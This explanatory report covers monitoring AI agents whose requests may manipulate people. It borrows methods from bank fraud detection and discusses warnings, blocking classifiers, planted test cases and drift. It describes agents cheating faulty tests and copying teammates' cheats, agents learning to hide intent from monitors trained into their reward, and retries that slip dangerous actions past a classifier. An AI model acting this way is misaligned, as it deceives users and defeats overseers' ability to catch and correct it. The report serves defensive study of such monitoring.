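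Singapore police orders to freeze a scam target's bank accounts are meant as a "last resort", according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). The police consider, for example, whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that an order lasts 30 days and that the police can renew it up to five times, or about six months in total. The person can still withdraw money for daily living expenses. The minister who presented the law cited the case of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

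The police have used the power sparingly. They had issued two orders by 21 August 2025, according to Fintech News Singapore, and 12 by 15 February 2026, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). They had lifted one of the 12 early. By comparison, text alerts to people whom banks had identified as potential victims reached more than 14,200 people in the first half of 2025 and helped avert S$145 million in losses, by the authorities' estimate.

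The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. It attributes these declines to a range of measures, including orders to technology companies to combat impersonation. A dozen account restrictions could hardly have had much effect on a total of many thousands of cases.

The main objection to such a law is that adults have the right to spend their own money, even foolishly. The police may also be wrong about a relationship or an investment, and someone who loses access to their savings is harmed even if the order is later lifted. Supporters can reply that a person who sends money to an invented lover has not really chosen to give it to a criminal, and that the order is temporary. But this argument could justify overriding almost anyone who acts on a mistaken belief, so the evidence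 of deception has to be strong.

Milder restrictions would partly address the objection. A member of Singapore's parliament asked the government about setting transaction limits and letting regular bill payments continue, so that victims would not have to apply for each withdrawal.

The objection is stronger when a consumer uses an agent for personal decisions than when an employer blocks an agent's request to an employee, because in the employer's case the password and the money belong to the company. If an agent gives a consumer one-sided advice about a legal but risky investment, the provider could show the missing information and offer a delay, but leave the decision to the consumer. Blocking would be easier to justify if the agent had invented the investment's past returns.

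### Warnings about manipulation by an AI

Two experiments in 2026 tested warnings about an AI system's own messages. In August, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 turns, the chatbot followed a script to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human experiences, slip in an unrequested topic or encourage something harmful. A separate model checked for these behaviours. In two of the five groups, when the model found one, an animated dog barked and a message prompted the participant to reconsider what the chatbot had said.

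| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative turns that people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning at the time, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no protection. In one task, the chatbot recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

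Yet the people who resisted more did not report more manipulation. Across the five groups, 80% of participants flagged nothing, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much manipulation they thought they had seen. Recognising manipulation and resisting it are therefore separate outcomes. A company that judged its warnings by how many employees reported suspicious requests could drop a warning that worked, or keep one that made people more aware without changing what they did.

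The experiment doesn't show that a compulsory reply is worse than a dismissable warning, because the difference between those two groups was not significant. In the dismissable group, about a third of the warnings appeared on turns with no scripted manipulation. People still heeded the warnings, but more than a third of the chatbot's turns were scripted to be manipulative. An employee who sees 48 false warnings for each real one may learn to dismiss them all.

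In the October experiment by Smith and colleagues, an agent secretly steered 488 people towards harmful choices, such as high-risk financial decisions. An interface called DISARM gave 238 of them fuller explanations. After the agent's third reply, they saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and they could click for an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive.

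Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved towards the agent's objective by an average of 15.3 points without explanations and 3.3 points with them. The explanations also made people trust the agent much less, but had a smaller effect on whether they intended to follow its advice. Even with the tags on screen, 40.5% of participants' messages contained no resistance.

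The agent had to choose a tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice as a tag, whereas a real monitor would have to detect the tactic. When two human annotators tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model barely agreed with either of them. The 78% reduction in belief change therefore measures the effect that accurate explanations can have, not the effect that a working detector would have.

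The cost rule needs a more cautious estimate of the harm a warning averts, because the dismissable warnings in *AI Watchdog* reduced compliance by about a quarter. Suppose the monitor in the million-request example sends its 4,083 alerts to the recipients as warnings. At half a minute each and $60 an hour, reading them costs about $2,000. If recipients refuse 10% of the 4,000 honest requests among them, roughly as in the Alipay test, and each refusal costs $20 to sort out, that adds $8,000. If half of the recipients would have complied without a warning, the warnings prevent about ten harmful answers a month, at about $970 each. Paying reviewers to check every alert and block the harmful requests costs about $490 per harmful answer prevented, if the reviewers make no mistakes.

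### Stopping an agent afterwards or refusing beforehand

A company can block a request only if the monitor finishes checking it before the person answers. OpenAI's monitoring for developers reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action. Even an alert that records a successful block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, so OpenAI tells developers to check their own records.

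A false alarm can also disrupt legitimate work, because the API offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI advises developers not to retry the work automatically and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A monitor that checks actions after they happen therefore needs strong evidence before it stops an agent, but waiting for that evidence gives the agent more time to act.

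Anthropic uses a classifier to check its coding agent's actions before they run. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and hands over to a person, or ends the process if there is no user interface. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once.

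Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-alarm rate on everyday actions. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty mistaken refusals. On the harder tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, where consent was unclear, the classifier blocked 32% of harmless actions. Twenty mistaken refusals would then take only about 60 harmless actions, and the person would be interrupted often.

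Retries also give an agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that keeps trying until its third refusal has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real figure could be lower, because similar attempts are likely to be blocked for the same reason, or higher, because the agent learns from each refusal what to change.

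The same design could work for requests to people. The monitor could hold the migration agent's message and reply: "The read-only account can export the records. Use it, or explain why it won't work." An agent that made an honest mistake can correct it without troubling anyone, and the company doesn't have to decide whether the request was manipulation. But the monitor should treat a reworded request as the same request, even if the agent sends it to a different person. For requests for administrator passwords, handing the case to a person after the second attempt would be safer than waiting for the twentieth.

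If the person has already answered, the company's options depend on what they gave away. It can change a password or withdraw a permission, and it may be able to recall a payment, but it can't take back data that the agent has already copied or a passport number that an outsider has seen. Permissions that expire after a day limit the damage even when the monitor detects nothing.

### Choosing a response

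The table below combines the harm a wrong answer would do, whether the company could reverse it, and the calibrated probability that the request is manipulative. An average alert in the million-request example has a probability of about 2%, which puts it in the middle column. The boundaries are a starting point based on the cost rule, and each company should adjust them to its own costs. Every request goes into the log, whichever action the table gives.

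| Harm if the person complies | Below 1% | 1% to 20% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible, such as an unwanted change to a draft | Log only | Log only | Return to the agent |
| Minor but irreversible, such as a $100 payment | Log only | Warn the recipient | Return to the agent, and block if it asks again |
| Severe but reversible, such as publishing faulty code that staff can roll back | Log, and make any permission expire | Delay until a reviewer has checked it | Block, and have a person check the agent's other work |
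| Severe and irreversible, such as a large payment to a new account or deleting the only backup | Require confirmation by a second person | Delay until a second person has checked the records | Block, and stop the agent |

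## Testing the monitor when confirmed cases are scarce

A monitor's alerts show how often it raises false alarms, but not how much manipulation it misses. In the example of a million requests a month, reviewers who check every alert find 83 real cases and 4,000 false alarms. They would find the same numbers if the monitor had missed 1,700 manipulative requests instead of 17, even though its detection rate would be below 5% instead of 83%.

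To tell these situations apart, a company needs evidence about requests that raised no alert. Banks need the same kind of evidence about payments, but what they get is late and incomplete.

### Labels that come late, selectively or never

Banks get quick labels only for the payments that investigators check. For the rest, they wait for customers to complain. After a set time, such as a month, they count every undisputed payment as genuine, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe.

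*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the payments company Ant International took to learn that payments were fraudulent. Of the frauds from April and May 2026 that the company knew about by late October, it had learned of 65.5% within 30 days, 85.7% within 60 days and 98.3% within 120 days. These figures leave out frauds that nobody had reported.

The delay makes a detector look better than it is, because banks confirm its catches sooner than its misses. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 frauds, and investigators confirm those 60 within days. If customers report the other 40 at the pace Han and colleagues measured, the bank knows of 26 of them after a month. It would calculate a detection rate of 60 out of 86, or 70%, when the true rate is 60%. Waiting four months would correct nearly all of this error. But if the detector also missed another 20 frauds that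 victims never report, the true rate is 50%, and waiting longer won't reveal it.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes counting each unlabelled payment by the detector's estimated probability of fraud. A payment with a 2% probability counts as 0.02 frauds until its label arrives. In the paper's tests, this improved the estimated detection rate on some real data sets but only partly corrected precision. The estimates are only as good as the detector's probabilities. If a request monitor fails to detect a lie because it assigned the lie a low probability of being deceptive, that lie adds almost nothing to the estimated number of misses.

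Companies can also watch for changes that are visible without labels, such as a shift in the detector's scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested such indicators on about 590,000 payments. They detected every artificial change that altered the payments' features, but missed one that changed only which payments were fraudulent. In a companion study of 1.37 million loans, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, the indicators did not move at all after a change of the second kind. Similarly, if an agent starts giving false reasons in the same words it used for true ones, the monitor's scores may not shift.

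#### Labels only for the cases someone investigated

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) points out that investigators have time for only some cases and choose the ones that already look suspicious. A new detector tested on their verdicts may score well just by agreeing with the old detector.

In an example from *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of 308 couriers at a simulated company were stealing orders. It built a detector from the company's earlier decisions, counting a courier as a thief if the risk software had deactivated the account or staff had confirmed a theft. The detector had a high AUC against these labels, 0.932, but the labels were reliable in only one direction, so the score did not show how well the detector identified thieves. The instructions had recommended using the earlier decisions, and Astra noted that they were not independent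 proof of intent.

Statistics alone can't easily recover the cases that investigators missed. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies Greek energy firms, most of which had no confirmed verdict. If the authorities have confirmed fraud at 2% of firms in a sector, it could be that 2% cheat and the authorities catch them all, or that 4% cheat and half escape.

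Bourazas and colleagues tested their method on an invented population in which a third of the fraudulent firms had escaped detection. The method started from an assumption of 24% and estimated 23%, so the data had barely changed the figure. It was better at ranking firms by risk. If every fraudulent firm is equally likely to escape detection, ranking doesn't require knowing how many escaped.

### When the person affected is satisfied

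Fraud victims have a reason to complain because they are missing money, but someone who has been manipulated may be pleased with the outcome. Sharma and colleagues examined feedback from Claude.ai users and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This held for each of the three types of distortion.

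These ratings come only from people who chose to give feedback, and they record what people thought of a conversation rather than its later effects. Some users who sent personal messages written by the assistant later expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A rating collected at the end of the conversation would have missed this.

If a company copied the banks' rule and counted every undisputed request as harmless, it would record its agents' most convincing manipulation as good behaviour. A detector trained on those records would learn to let similar requests through. Using a model instead of users to judge the requests may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

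A company could instead give people the missing facts and ask what they would have done. In the migration example, it could ask the engineer, "Would you have sent the administrator password if you had known that the read-only account could export the records?" This question is closer to the definition of manipulation than asking whether the agent was helpful. Some people might say no just to appear careful, however. There also seem to be no published tests of this approach.

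### Reading requests that raised no alert

The most direct way to find what the monitor missed is for reviewers to read a random sample of the requests it passed. Random sampling also avoids the bias of reading only suspicious cases. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigated the claims its model scored highest. The results suggested that such a model may never learn the true pattern of fraud. The model did appear to learn it when the insurer picked claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be picked.

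The sample would have to be very large, because in the million-request example only about one in 59,000 passed requests is a miss. Reviewers who read 10,000 of them would have a 16% chance of finding at least one miss. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 175,000, which would take about 14,600 hours and cost almost $880,000.

Fraud researchers often assume much heavier checking than this company could manage. The lowest audit rate in Deng's main experiments was 5% of cases, which would be 50,000 requests a month here. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check takes time away from suspicious ones.

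Reviewers can find more misses by reading more of the requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 10 of the month's 17 misses are among the 10,000 requests in that band. If reviewers read a random 3,000 of these, at a cost of about $15,000, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one miss.

Reviewers read 30% of the band, so each miss they find counts as 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 misses, in the estimate of the total. Han and colleagues weight their test payments in the same way.

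Reviewers still need to sample the other 986,000 requests, because the most convincing lies may have very low scores. But if they read 1,000 of them, finding one miss gives an estimate of 986 misses for the whole group, and finding none gives an estimate of zero. The true number in this example is seven. These estimates are correct on average but of little use for a single month, so the company also needs planted cases.

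### Designing planted cases

Planted cases can keep reviewers alert. They are also the easiest way to measure the detection rate, because the company knows in advance which requests are manipulative.

The people who build the monitor should not write the test, since they will tend to think of tricks it already handles. A database engineer could write believable excuses for needing a password, and a security tester could write cases in which outsiders hide instructions in web pages. The company could also tell an agent in a closed test environment to obtain a password it doesn't need, and save the messages it produces. These will probably sound more like a real agent's messages than ones written by people, though an agent following such an order may behave differently from one that starts misleading people on its own.

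#### Pairs that differ only in the facts

A good way to match planted cases to real ones is to take a real, harmless request and change the records behind it but keep its wording. This gives two requests with the same text, one accurate and one misleading.

| Request | Records that make it misleading | Records that make it honest |
|---|---|---|
| "No other account can export the records." | The read-only account has export rights | Only the administrator has export rights |
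| "The old server shuts down at midnight." | Nobody has scheduled a shutdown | Operations scheduled it last week |
| "The supplier has new bank details." | The details came from an unknown web page | Accounts confirmed them with the supplier by phone |

A monitor that flags both versions is reacting to the wording, while one that passes both has missed the evidence in the records. Testers should also include cases where every statement is true, such as the three permissions that together gave an agent control of a website. In the harmless version, the agent would receive the same three permissions, but a separate safeguard would still require a person to approve each change.

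Other details can give a planted case away. If every planted request arrives on a Tuesday from a newly created agent, the monitor may score well just by flagging those details. The company can check for this by mixing planted and real requests and asking employees who haven't seen them to pick out the planted ones. If the employees do better than guessing, the planted requests need more work.

#### Keeping the test secret

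Someone outside the development team should hold the planted cases. That person can give developers one set to work with and keep a second set sealed, sharing only the monitor's overall results on it. Once developers have examined a sealed case, it should move to the working set, because they may adjust the monitor to catch that exact case.

The list of planted cases should also stay out of any log the monitor can read. Analysts need the list to remove planted cases from training data and from estimates of the base rate. Planted requests for passwords should use dummy accounts, and most tests can stop the message before it reaches an employee. Testing how employees respond involves deceiving them, so the company should tell staff beforehand that such tests take place.

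#### Including harmless requests that look suspicious

A test that contains only manipulation would give a perfect score to a monitor that flags everything. The test therefore also needs harmless requests, including some that look like manipulation. *FraudSMSWalker* (2026), which tests AI agents on text messages and the web pages they link to, includes genuine messages that resemble scams but make sense for the service that sent them. Two people independently checked 140 of its cases. After they resolved their disagreements, their verdicts matched the published labels 98% of the time.

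Difficult harmless cases show where the monitor goes wrong, but not how many false alarms it will raise in a normal month. That number has to be estimated from real traffic, where harmless requests are plentiful. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions, which gives a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. In the million-request example, that would mean 2,900 to 5,400 false alarms a month.

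A small test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI investigator on 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate payments, because a random sample would have contained very few frauds. If a monitor raised no false alarms on 30 harmless requests, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. With about a million harmless requests a month, that would mean nearly 100,000 false alarms.

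### What a small test can establish

Anthropic's classifier missed about 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in its test. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In a month with 100 manipulative requests, a monitor with the same range could be expected to miss between 9 and 30. Anthropic would need around 220 cases to narrow the range to about five percentage points either side of 17%.

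The interval does not account for uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the 52 cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

Synthetic cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but a larger test isn't necessarily a better one. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, with an interval from 4.4% to 7.3%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the real overeager actions. The synthetic test measures the miss rate for data theft precisely, but a company that used it to predict the miss rate for overeager actions would expect far too few misses.

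A monitor that catches all of n independent test cases could still have a miss rate of up to about 3 / n, or more exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the base rate after a clean sample. If the monitor catches all of 50 planted cases, it could still miss up to about 6% of similar requests. To show that it misses less than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.

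The cases also have to be independent. If testers write ten stories and a language model rewrites each one 30 times, the monitor may catch all 300 versions because it recognises the ten stories. In the worst case, the 300 versions count as only ten cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

### From detection to protection

Catching a planted case is only one step in preventing harm. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how AI companies test the monitors that review their internal agents' work after the fact. It concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of these systems from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject.

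Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged case before a person sees it. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four measurements, each corresponding to a step between a manipulative request and a successful response. The example rates below include the 83% detection rate of Anthropic's classifier and the 49% rate at which professional analysts at an online merchant rejected frauds. The rates for coverage and response are invented.

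| Step | What GovAI wants companies to report | Example rate | Requests remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agents' output that they monitor, by type of deployment | 95% | 95 |
| Detection | Share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer | 83% | 79 |
| Review | Share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates | 49% | 39 |
| Response | Time between an attack and its detection | 80% in time | 31 |

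GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, because otherwise the detection and review figures mean little.

Overall protection is the product of the four rates:

0.95 × 0.83 × 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.31

The company could accurately report a detection rate of 83% while stopping only 31% of manipulative requests. A perfect detector would raise the share stopped to only 37%, while reviewers who recognised 90% of the real cases they saw would raise it to 57%. This company should therefore improve its reviews before its detector.

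Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate describes the cases that the previous step passed on. Reviewers may do well on obvious cases but badly on the subtle ones that a better detector would send them. The safest test is therefore to send planted cases through the whole system, from the agent's message to the final response, and count how many the company stops in time. If it stops 31 out of 100, the 95% interval for the share it stops is 23% to 41%.

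These losses also make the monitor less cost-effective. At the rates in the table, the company spends nearly as much on reviews as it would with perfect coverage and reviewers, but prevents far fewer harmful answers. If half of the recipients would comply, the break-even harm rises from about $490 to about $1,250.

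## Keeping detection working as agents and tactics change

A monitor that stops 31 of 100 planted cases in March may stop fewer in September, even if nobody has changed it. Fraud researchers call this decline "drift". It can happen because people and agents take on different work, because those who misuse agents learn what gets caught, or because the company moves to a new model. Retraining the monitor on recent requests helps when the work has changed. It helps less against an opponent who will adapt to the retrained version, and a monitor can become useless if the agent learns from its decisions.

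### When ordinary requests change

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured how much card payments in Belgian shops changed over 92 days in spring 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a model on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on another 5,000 from each. The model did well if people had shopped differently on the two days, and could only guess if the days were alike.

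The days fell into four groups: ordinary working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the school holidays. Most of the drift therefore followed the calendar and would reverse by itself.

Lucas and colleagues then added the type of day to a fraud detector's inputs. Its average score, which rewards both catching fraud and avoiding false alarms, rose only from 0.199 to 0.204. The score improved in three of the five test weeks and fell in two, and the researchers warn that better features could erase the gain. Ordinary variation between weeks was much larger, with scores from 0.131 to 0.288 without the added input, so anyone comparing two weeks could have concluded that the detector had broken or recovered.

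The method needs no labels, which makes it useful for agents' requests. A company can train a simple model on this month's requests and last month's, and look at which features the model uses to tell them apart. It might find that a new ticket system makes every agent mention a deadline. The comparison won't show whether the reasons agents give have become less true.

Suppose honest agents send more urgent payment requests at the end of each quarter, and the false-alarm rate doubles from 0.4% to 0.8% for a week. With a million requests a month, reviewers would get about 2,000 false alarms that week instead of 1,000. The company could temporarily raise the threshold for payment requests, using the previous quarter-end as a guide. If it raised the threshold permanently, it would miss more manipulation during the other twelve weeks of the quarter.

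### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Criminals change their methods in response to the controls they meet. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) gives Federal Reserve figures for the period when American shops and banks were switching to chip cards, which are harder to copy.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
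| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud as a share of all card spending | 0.136% | 0.135% |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, and the overall rate hardly moved. The figures can't show how much of the remote fraud came from criminals who would otherwise have copied cards. Some of it would probably have happened anyway as online shopping grew.

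In the UK, losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance credits chips for the long decline and says that criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries without chip and PIN. Remote purchase fraud cost about as much in 2025 (£423.5 million) as in 2016 (£432.3 million), but cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million. Criminals now often trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect online payments. Even so, UK Finance credits these passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss per case.

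Criminals who can't get past a login check can instead persuade the customer to make the payment. Between 2020 and 2025, UK losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 10%, while losses from authorised scams rose by 37%. UK Finance has no comparable figures for authorised scams before 2020, so the series can't show what happened when banks first tightened their checks. The EBA has also warned about manipulation of payers in Europe, and Payment Expert (2025) reports that the share of credit transfer fraud involving it rose sharply from 2023 to 2024. However, the EBA advises caution about trends because its data cover only three years.

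A request monitor could have the same effect. If it blocks requests for passwords in the company chat, outsiders who plant instructions for agents may try to obtain lasting permissions instead, or have the agent ask by phone. Password alerts would fall, and the monitor would appear to have solved the problem. The company should therefore count confirmed cases across all channels and types of request, and its random audits should include the types it exempts from checking.

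### A detector that expects its opponent to react

Retraining deals with a new tactic only after the tactic has worked for a while. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to get ahead of the opponent by treating detection as a game between a player who builds a detector and an adversary who changes malicious messages to get past it. Every change has a drawback for the adversary. A spammer who rewrites an advertisement too heavily, for example, no longer sells anything.

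The detector in the paper adds up the evidence from each feature of a message and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The adversary looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if getting the message through is worth that effort.

The earlier example of a learned detector shows why it matters how much an adversary loses by dropping a feature. The detector gave the migration agent's request odds of 720 to 9,999 of being manipulative, or about 7%, partly because an invented deadline had multiplied the odds by four. If reviewers see only requests above 2%, removing the deadline would lower the odds to 180 to 9,999, or 1.8%, and nobody would review the request. The adversary loses almost nothing by dropping the deadline, whereas dropping the password would defeat the purpose of the request.

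The detector's best reply is to work out what disguised messages will look like. For any message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the malicious messages x that the adversary would turn into x′:

P(x′ | malicious, after changes) = Σ P(x | malicious), over every x that the adversary would change into x′

The sum also includes x′ itself if the adversary would send it unchanged. A harmless-looking message becomes more suspicious if the adversary would disguise another message to look exactly like it.

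Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, but missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add words. A filter designed to account for the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the one designed to account for the replacements missed 164.

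These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the adversary knows the detector's exact model but believes the detector isn't expecting any changes. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to hold in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. The prepared filter also faced exactly the opponent it had prepared for. When the researchers let the game continue for many rounds with added words, the game never reached a stable state. Words that had worked as a disguise stopped working, the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

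A company can't specify how hard evasion would be for everyone who might misuse its agents, but it can still ask how hard each feature would be to change. Wording is very easy to change, because a language model can rephrase a request in a second. The thing requested, the permissions an agent already holds and the contents of a database it can't edit are much harder to change. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to signs that an AI system is operating outside human control. It rates activity at an inhuman pace as a weak sign because that pace is easy to mimic.

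### When the agent learns from the monitor

Developers can train agents, which banks can't do with fraudsters, and using a monitor's verdicts in that training seems like a convenient way to make agents more honest. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Suppose the developer deducts points whenever the monitor flags a request, and the monitor flags 830 of 1,000 misleading requests during training. The other 170 lose no points, and those that got the agent what it needed score well, so training makes requests like them more likely.

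In a fairly good outcome, training eliminates the kinds of manipulative request that the monitor flagged and leaves the other kinds unchanged. Manipulation falls by 83%, but the monitor detects none of the remaining manipulative requests, so it would raise no alert if they became more common. They might, because training rewards them. The agent could also learn to make honest requests, which pass the monitor too. That is more likely if people usually grant honest requests.

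*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises evidence of this problem in coding tasks. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that concealment can also arise when training penalises only the final actions, and that it carries over to new tasks. Neither result concerns requests to people, but the incentive is the same.

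A developer can create a weaker form of this incentive by accident. Releasing whichever version of an agent raises the fewest alerts favours versions that pass the monitor. Removing flagged conversations from the training data has the same effect if misleading ones that nobody flagged stay in.

The developer should keep at least one detector out of both training the agent and choosing between its versions. If alerts from the monitor used in training fall by 80% while the separate detector's findings fall by only 10%, the agent has probably learned to pass the first monitor rather than to be honest. Training on cases that people have investigated is safer than training on the monitor's raw verdicts, though an agent could learn to convince investigators too. A company that buys its agents should ask the developer which monitors were used in training.

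### When many agents fail together

Suppose a monitor catches 83% of misleading requests, and 200 agents each send one. If the requests are unrelated, the monitor will miss about 34, and the chance that it misses all 200 is practically zero. If the agents are copies of one model that write the same message in the same situation, the monitor will probably catch either all 200 or none. It still misses 34 on average, but the chance that it misses all 200 is now 17%.

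Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other while they work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so agents could pass it only by cheating. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any problem they couldn't solve. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

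Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it, and most copied one that was labelled as rejected in the record. When the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated too. The 34% is hard to interpret alone because, in other experiments, between 0% and 44% of agents cheated without seeing any cheat, depending on the set-up. The label experiments are better evidence because agents saw the same cheat and only its recorded outcome changed.

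In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Warnings worked better early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it already showed the cheat as accepted.

The effect was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The experiments also used only programming problems, and agents that saw the cheat learned a working method as well as what the team tolerated. A misleading request might spread less easily if the agents reading it have no use for the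 same trick.

The ticket system in an office is a shared record of this kind. If the monitor blocks a misleading request but leaves its text in the ticket, other agents can read it and may try something similar. The company could move blocked requests to a log that agents can't read, though Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread. Restarting an agent may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

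### A maintenance schedule

The intervals below are reasonable starting points, since nobody seems to have measured the best ones for monitors of agents' requests.

| Task | When |
|---|---|
| Read a random sample of requests that raised no alert, including exempt types | Every week |
| Compare requests with last month's and with the same season's | Every month |
| Run secret planted cases through the whole system | Every month |
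| Retrain learned detectors | Every quarter, or sooner if the planted cases show a decline |
| Review each rule and decide whether to keep it | Every six months |
| Repeat all the tests | Before any change to the agent's model, the judge's model or their instructions |

The more cases the company plants, the sooner it will notice a decline. Suppose it plants 50 a month and investigates whenever the monitor misses 14 or more. A monitor that still catches 83% will trigger an unnecessary investigation in about 4% of months. A monitor that has slipped to 70% will trigger one in about 67% of months, so the decline could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. If the company planted 200 cases a month and investigated at 44 or more misses, it would almost certainly notice in the first month.

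A retrained detector can catch new tactics but miss some that the old one caught. The company can run it beside the old one for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and have reviewers look at the requests the two classify differently. Before deleting a rule that has caught nothing for six months, the company can switch it to log-only. The rule will then take up none of the reviewers' time, but the company can still check the log to see if the old trick has returned.

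Because detectors should fail for different reasons, the judge should preferably come from a different model family than the agent. A judge built on the same model may accept the same bad excuses as the agent.

Results for one model are a poor guide to the next. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. Before a new agent goes live, the company can give the old and new versions the same tasks in a closed environment and compare what they ask people for. But testing before release isn't enough. Bollinger and colleagues see the main gap in current practice as the one between laboratory evaluation and what happens once a system is running inside an institution. Operators also change. As agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done, so a monitor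 that relies on careful recipients may have less careful ones within months.

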